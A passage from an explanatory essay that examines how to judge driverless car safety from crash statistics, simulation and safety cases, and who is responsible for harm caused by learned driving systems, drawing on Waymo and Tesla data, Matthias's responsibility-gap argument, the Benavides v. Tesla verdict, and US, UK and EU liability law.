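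The result also depends on which deaths count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports the death of a man in Dallas who was hit by a car and then struck a Waymo car in the opposite lane. Waymo's other comparisons include such crashes regardless of fault. A fair comparison of deaths would have to count human drivers' crashes the same way, and use a death rate for city streets instead of all US roads.

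Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. They conclude that companies cannot prove their cars safe just by driving them. However, a larger improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% below the human rate would have an 87% chance of having no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, which would be few enough to show that it was safer.

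At its recent pace, Waymo would reach 578 million miles in about a year and a half. It had driven just over 220 million by the end of March (Waymo, 2026) and added about 51 million in the next three months. Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week when he wrote that, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* quotes a more recent company figure of over half a million. Koopman's estimate is out of date, but he is still right that nobody knows the effect on deaths.

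### Why Tesla's figures are not comparable

Tesla publishes safety figures for its supervised software. A Basenor headline about these figures described the software as twice as safe as manual driving over 12 billion miles. The figures measure the software together with the person watching it. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once per 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once per million miles, but without the driver it would crash 100 times as often.

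Drivers also choose when to use the software. If they switch it off in heavy rain, those difficult miles count as manual driving. And more than half of Tesla's supervised miles were outside urban areas, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

Tesla's driverless taxis would make a fairer comparison, but outsiders can't calculate their crash rate. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS notes that companies other than Waymo release little or no mileage data. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. Tesla also blacked out the crash descriptions.

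Even if the mileage were known, a short clean record would be weak evidence of safety. If Tesla's taxis had driven one million miles in those months without an injury crash, the upper bound on their injury crash rate would be about 3 per million miles. That is more than four times Waymo's rate of 0.67 and not far below the human rate of 3.77.

### Old miles and new software

All these calculations assume that the cars' crash rate stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that researchers commonly do this when they study a safety technology, and that recent miles make up a larger share of the total because the fleet has grown.

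The combined record does provide evidence about recent versions. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes both at 220 million miles and at 271.3 million. If the reduction over the last 51 million miles had been only 60%, the overall reduction would have fallen to about 78%. Waymo's process for approving new software has therefore probably not let through a version that made ordinary crashes much more common.

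Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new version is more dangerous. If a fleet drove 4 million miles a week and used a new version for six weeks, it would cover 24 million miles. At Waymo's past rate, about 0.27 crashes with a serious injury or death would be expected over that distance. Even if the new version were five times as dangerous, there would be a 27% chance of seeing none. Counting all injury crashes would reveal a problem sooner, because doubling their rate would raise the expected number from about 16 to 32.

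A company could count each mile driven before an update as a fraction of a mile driven after it. At one tenth, 250 million old miles would count as 25 million. But to justify the fraction, the company needs to know how much the update changed, which is hard to tell after retraining a network. The updates that Li, Mao and colleagues tested changed the results in many individual scenes but moved the overall pass rate much less. Old miles are therefore better evidence about a new version's average performance than about any particular behaviour.

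The main weakness in the argument for trusting a safety record alone is that earlier versions of the software drove the miles. Applying that record to the next version requires either some understanding of what changed or a new set of tests.

### Simulation and safety cases

Simulation lets engineers repeat the same tests on every version of the software. In *Replaying Real Life* (2021), Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure quickly on the road. But the original crashes came from human mistakes, so the tests couldn't show what new mistakes the software might make.

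Outside organisations can also run tests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware demonstrated only 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also revealed dangerous situations the researchers had not known about. Such tests can rule out a very unsafe system before it carries passengers, but the reliability of a good result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

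A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles and other autonomous products, specifies what such an argument should cover but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as low sun preventing a camera from detecting a pedestrian. Engineers who follow it try to reduce the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones.

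In a safety case for how a car responds to school buses, engineers might claim that the car recognises an extended stop arm, stays still while the arm is out, and does so even if a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. Each claim needs its own evidence. When the software changes, engineers have to decide which claims the change could affect and test those again. Test results alone can be the evidence, so nobody has to explain the network's weights.

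A company's safety evaluation can leave out a hazard or underestimate how much a change affects the car's driving. Waymo says it evaluates every new configuration against set criteria and uses a safety case to check that this process is sound, but its August 2025 release still introduced the school-bus fault.

### Faults that an average can miss

Cars with a low overall injury rate can still be a serious danger to a small group. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, and a network does not reliably recognise them. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would injure about one wheelchair user. If Waymo's cars injured them at three times the human rate, there would be about three such crashes, and the overall reduction in pedestrian injuries would fall only from 93% to about 90%. Three crashes would also be too few to establish the pattern statistically.

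Breaking down the results by crash type helps. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers, points out that a type's share of all crashes falls when its rate falls by more than the total. The rate of Waymo's front-to-rear crashes fell by 48%, which was less than the total, so their share rose from about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers to about 48% of Waymo's. But researchers can only use categories that appear in the data. Someone would have to think of a category for wheelchair users, and illegal passes of school buses don't appear in injury statistics unless someone gets hurt.

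Every car in a fleet can also make the same mistake. Human drivers make mistakes largely independently, and the usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent too. Suppose a shared software fault causes 50 serious crashes in a single day, about once every 500 million miles. There would be a 58% chance that this had not happened in Waymo's first 271.3 million miles. If it had not, the record would show a 95% reduction in serious crashes, although the true long-run reduction would be about 48%.

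Understanding AI describes a milder case from April 2026, when Apollo Go's driverless taxis appeared to shut down at the same time across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed.

Crash rates from one place may not apply in another. Waymo's comparison covers five areas with little snow and leaves out freeways. Its reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, which is good evidence that its cars would also do well in another large, warm city, but poor evidence of how they would do in Boston in January. Early crash rates in a new city are also weak evidence. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there over more than 21 million miles, though the two figures measure different types of crash.

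### The cost of waiting for explanations

None of these objections shows that a readable system would be safer. Investigators could trace the braking logic in the Tempe crash, but only after the car had killed someone. Anyone can read Autoware's rules for passing a parked car, but Autoware still did very badly in the Michigan tests. An explanation protects people only once engineers have used it to repair the fault.

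Waiting for explanations can also lead to avoidable deaths. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, from RAND, discusses a study in which Kalra and Groves compared introducing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary of the result, introducing the slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm.

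By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 43 crashes with a serious injury or death over 200 million miles, roughly a year of Waymo's recent driving, and its cars would have about two. If a regulator stopped the service for a year until the company could explain its network, and people drove those miles themselves, the expected number of such crashes would rise by about 40. This estimate assumes that Waymo's record will hold for the next year's software and roads. A company that hasn't published a comparable record can't use the estimate to support its own case.

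Regulators can ask for explanations without stopping the service, as NHTSA did over the school buses. A regulator could also limit driving only in the situation where a fault keeps recurring, and lift the limit once the company explains the fault or shows through new tests that it is gone.

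## Who is responsible for what a learned system does

Even if driverless cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do, they will still hurt some. When a person is driving, the same person often caused the crash, can explain why it happened, deserves the blame and owes the victim money. These are four different senses of responsibility, and when a learned system is driving, they may not all apply to the same party.

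### Cause, reasons, blame and compensation

If a driverless car with a learned planner brakes late and hits a cyclist, the company that put the car on the road helped cause the injury, since the cyclist would otherwise have been unhurt. But causing harm is not enough for blame. A driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel may cause a crash without doing anything wrong.

Being responsible can also mean being able to give reasons for what happened, so that others can judge those reasons. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber could give its reason for the one-second braking delay, and investigators could criticise that reason.

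Someone deserves blame if they knew or should have known about a danger and wrongly failed to deal with it. They can owe compensation without deserving blame. For example, an employer may have to pay for damage that a careless employee caused, even if it chose and supervised the employee well.

Learned driving most directly threatens the ability to give reasons for what a car does. Nobody at the company decided that the car should wait so long before braking for the cyclist. Engineers can explain why they chose the recordings, reward and tests they used, but those reasons may not explain the late braking. How much of this ability is lost varies, since Waymo could explain its original school-bus fault in a few sentences. Losing it makes blame harder to assign, because a bad decision is harder to find, but it matters less for compensation, because a law can specify who pays.

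### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. It has four steps:

1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. The people who use or supervise the machine often cannot do so either, and nobody else can.
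4. So nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that learns from traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. In Matthias's account, programmers used to write every instruction and could find and fix every error. Now they can only infer what a neural network has learned by testing it, and a machine that keeps learning may change again after the test.

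Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, including liability to pay, which makes the conclusion too broad. Even if it is unjust to blame someone who lacked control, it may be fair to make a company that profits from a risky product pay for the damage.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is plausible if "control" means some control over the risk, but Matthias needs it to mean control over the particular action. He says in a footnote that a statistic about how often lifts perform well doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. But people often blame someone for taking a risk even when that person didn't know how it would turn out. A drunk driver doesn't know whom they will hit, or whether they will hit anyone. Similarly, if tests show that a car fails to brake for one in 10,000 pedestrians at night, and the fleet will meet a million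 of these pedestrians, the company should expect about 100 failures. Releasing that car can be reckless even though nobody can say which pedestrians are in danger.

The second premise is weaker for today's cars than for the lift, because a car's weights normally stay fixed until the company updates them. The company can therefore test the same network that will drive. It can also control a network without understanding it, as Waymo did when it barred its cars from faster roads when flooding was a risk.

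The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can be responsible for unjustified harm inflicted by autonomous weapons because they are in command. He rejects the assumption that they have no control over whether a weapon inflicts such harm. A company's managers have similar control when they decide where and when a fleet may drive.

Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machine. His view works well for demanding an answer, since the Austin school district could demand one from Waymo without knowing who had written or trained any part of the system. But if nobody at a company knows why its car acted as it did, the company may be unable to explain it even if it accepts that it should.

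Another, simpler reply to Matthias is that releasing a system one cannot predict is itself a choice. Somebody approved the release, knew that the system would make mistakes, and could have waited or limited it to fewer roads. Matthias partly accepts this. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without adequate warnings, but that there may have been no safer alternative. He also thinks society cannot do without learning machines. That is doubtful for driverless cars, because people can drive themselves while a company does more tests.

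The reply shows that somebody has to justify the release, but not that somebody deserves blame for every injury that follows. Suppose a company tests its cars thoroughly, discloses the risks, and releases them because they will prevent 90 of every 100 serious injuries. If the decision was right, the people who made it may deserve no blame for the ten that still happen.

Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be a problem, and challenges those who believe in it to say exactly when it occurs. An example in Matthias's own paper gives some support to Königs's doubt. A remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society shares the cost. A car crash differs because the victims didn't agree to take part, but insurance can still cover their losses even if nobody is found to be at fault.

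Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci explain why that may not be enough. They distinguish four responsibility gaps. The one Matthias described is a gap in culpability, or blame. The other three concern people's ability to account for what happened, the public's ability to get an account from those in power, and whether the people who build and use a system recognise and meet their duty to prevent harm. A compensation fund could pay every injured cyclist in full and still leave those three gaps open. Their distinction fits learned driving better than Matthias's single gap, because the people who approved a release can often be blamed even though the reasons for a particular manoeuvre may remain unknown.

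### A low threshold and a missing set of clips

Suppose an engineer named Anna writes a rule that makes a car brake when the time to collision falls below 1 second. One night, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, so it starts braking 20 metres from a pedestrian. It needs about 29 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it hits the pedestrian at about 11 metres per second.

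At another company, Ben prepares the training data for a learned planner. He removes half of its 200,000 night-time clips because the labelling software often marked pedestrians in the wrong place. The trained network also starts braking 20 metres from a pedestrian at night, and the same crash happens.

Anna could have worked out the danger in a minute. Ben could not have calculated where the car would start to brake, and removing badly labelled clips might have improved its driving. But he could have foreseen that losing half the night-time clips might make the car drive worse at night, and he could have asked for a test on night scenes.

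Investigators could use the car's log to trace Anna's mistake to the threshold, and probably to the record of her edit. They would have to suspect that clips were missing before they could trace Ben's mistake. They could then correct the labels, restore the clips and retrain the network. If the retrained network braked in time, the removal would be a likely cause, but they would need several training runs, with and without the clips, to rule out chance.

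Ben may still deserve as much blame as Anna. If he knew that the cars would drive at night and didn't tell anyone about the missing clips, he ignored an obvious risk. If he asked for a night test and a manager cancelled it, more of the blame belongs to the manager. Anna may deserve less if a trusted supplier had recommended 1 second for the speeds at which her car was meant to drive. Blame depends on what each of them could have found out and whether they tried. The use of training data changes how hard it was to find out.

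Now suppose fifty people prepared Ben's data, and each removed 2,000 night-time clips for a sensible reason, such as blurred images or duplicate scenes, making the same total of 100,000. Putting back any one person's clips would increase the remaining night-time data by only 2%, and the car would probably still brake late. None of the fifty made a clear mistake or could see much danger in removing their own 2,000 clips.

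Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than machine learning. Fifty people can also share responsibility for a hand-written rule, but a faulty rule contains a wrong number that any of them could notice. When fifty people remove examples from the training data, each removal may look right even if the total effect is harmful. Someone should have checked that total effect. If the company gave that job to a person who didn't do it, that person deserves blame. If it gave the job to nobody, the managers who organised the work deserve blame. More of the blame can therefore be assigned than it seems from looking only at the fifty people, although investigators may have to study how the company worked to find out who should have checked.

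### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person, or blame one person for a failure that many helped to cause. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents in automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame and legal punishment, which protects the technology.

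After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors concluded in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which ABC15 says carries a minimum prison sentence of one year. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

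The case fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and it was reasonable to hold her responsible for being distracted by her phone. But Uber had made the car depend on her attention, and the criminal case against her did not address the company's design decisions.

The prosecution also shows that readable software does not ensure that its designers are held responsible. Investigators had traced the braking delay to a decision at Uber, but prosecutors charged only the operator.

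Something similar could happen to remote assistants. The assistant in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals is easier to identify than the people who decided what the assistant would see, how much training to provide, and whether the car should accept an answer that conflicted with its own cameras.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in a civil case can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, as one did in August 2025 over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In the crash, a Tesla Model S killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

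The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's supervised driver assistance. He pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph, above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but it did not warn him about them or brake. Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, or about 46 metres at that speed, while McGee was looking for his phone.

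McGee admitted that he was responsible for watching the road. The jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla has to pay $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter wrongdoing, for a total of $243 million.

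The family didn't have to identify an engineer who had made a mistake, because the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design both concern the product. A design is defective under the first test if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. It is defective under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

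Most of the alleged defects were decisions about how people could use Autopilot. Tesla told drivers in the manual to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them switch it on elsewhere. The family's lawyers pointed out that General Motors already restricted its system to suitable roads. In three months, McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he frequently got it back by putting the car in park for a moment. A jury can judge these choices without knowing how the software selects a speed or a path, so the same criticism would apply if the car drove with a neural network.

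The family's expert, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking system had failed on its own, so she could not say definitively that the braking system was defective. The family's lawyers called the relationship between the systems opaque. The crash happened years before Tesla introduced version 12 of its self-driving software, so the problem predates end-to-end networks, though they can make it worse.

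The punitive damages are the most disputed part of the award, because they imply that Tesla deserves blame. Fortune (2025) reports that before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life". Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. That reason is weak on its own, because a driver can be careless and a company reckless in the same crash. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punishment is a separate question.

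Bloom refused in February to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The family replied that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November 2026, when Curley described Tesla's argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

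Even if Tesla loses, it may not pay the full amount. Michigan Public reports that the two sides agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla bases the limit on its own $43 million share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The family bases it on all $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million in punitive damages and leave the award unchanged.

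### Laws that do not require an engineer's error

American recall law also focuses on the product. In 1975 a US appeals court held, in a case about wheels on General Motors trucks, that a significant number of failures could establish a defect without an engineering explanation of why they happened. A regulator can therefore act on a pattern of late braking even if no one can explain why the network brakes late. This helps explain how Waymo could file three recalls with the cause field left blank.

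When a driverless car runs a red light, there is no driver for police to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend its permit. The notice is not itself a fine, and mainly creates a record that the regulator can act on. To issue one, an officer only has to describe what the car did.

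The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by naming in advance who is responsible. Before a self-driving car can be legally approved for the road, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car properly prompts them to. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold important information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

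This arrangement addresses the moral crumple zone well, because the person in the driver's seat no longer takes the blame by default for the software's driving. It covers only cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, so someone using a supervised system like Autopilot still has a driver's ordinary legal duties.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which deals with compensation, counts software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless, and this includes defects introduced by its later updates. The directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and member states have to put it into their own laws.

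The directive makes complex cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

Under such a rule, uncertainty like Cummings's about the emergency braking could count against the manufacturer. If the victim showed a braking defect was likely, the company would have to show there was none, and a company that could not explain its network might lose. That risk gives companies a financial reason to keep good records and make their software easier to examine. But the victim still needs some evidence, and the presumption could sometimes make a company pay for a crash its software did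 not cause.

### Blacked-out crash records

Outsiders can judge who is responsible for a crash only if they can find out what happened. US companies have to report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, which publishes the data. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* says that Tesla has blacked out the crash description in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports, citing confidential business information. The article says General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none.

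OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes three fatal cases. In October 2025, two Model 3 cars stopped on motorways in Florida and Arizona, and trucks hit them from behind. In May 2026, another Model 3 crashed in Texas after reaching 104 mph. Tesla reported that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged" shortly before each crash. The two stopped cars may have braked for something that wasn't there, or their drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill. Police had also suggested a medical emergency in the Texas crash. Tesla blacked out three pieces of information that could help tell these explanations apart.

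| Missing information | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Description of the crash | What the driver and the car did beforehand |
| Software version | Which system was in use, and whether a recent update had changed it |
| Whether the road was in the approved operating area | Whether Tesla let the driver use the system where it was not designed to work |

The last of these was central to the Benavides case. Without it, the public cannot tell whether a similar design choice contributed to other deaths.

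*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Such totals are a poor measure of how dangerous the software is, because they rise with the number of cars and the distance they drive. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports another death, in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed Phillip Eastman. The published data again list driver assistance as engaged, and Tesla blacked out other information.

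Software can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. In another Texas case, a Tesla drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. More complete records could therefore show that Tesla's software was at fault in some crashes and not in others.

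Tesla may have legitimate secrets to protect, and regulators and courts can still obtain the full versions of crash records that are redacted for the public. NHTSA is separately investigating how the company reports these crashes. But researchers, journalists and bereaved families have to wait for an official investigation or a lawsuit to see the redacted details. A company can withhold crash records for any kind of software, including hand-written driving rules.

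### What company liability can restore

Making the company liable solves much of the problem of many hands. A victim doesn't have to find out which of fifty people removed which training clips, and the company can usually pay more than any of them. The company also decides how much to spend on tests, so the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to prevent crashes.

A company can pay injury claims without finding out why its car failed. Suppose a fault injures one person a year, each claim costs $3 million, and finding and fixing the fault would cost $30 million. If money were the only consideration, paying claims would be cheaper than fixing the fault for almost ten years. Punitive damages, recalls and the loss of a permit can change that calculation. Settlements can also keep the reasons for a failure out of public view. Fortune notes that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in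 a settlement or dismissal before a jury hears them.

Liability therefore restores compensation well and blame to some extent. It restores reasons only if a court or regulator can make the company disclose what it knows, and even then the company may not know why the network braked when it did. The company can still account for its decisions about the network. In Ben's case, investigators could judge those decisions from a record of who removed the night-time clips and why, which tests followed, and who approved the release, even if nobody could explain what the network did in the last second before the crash.
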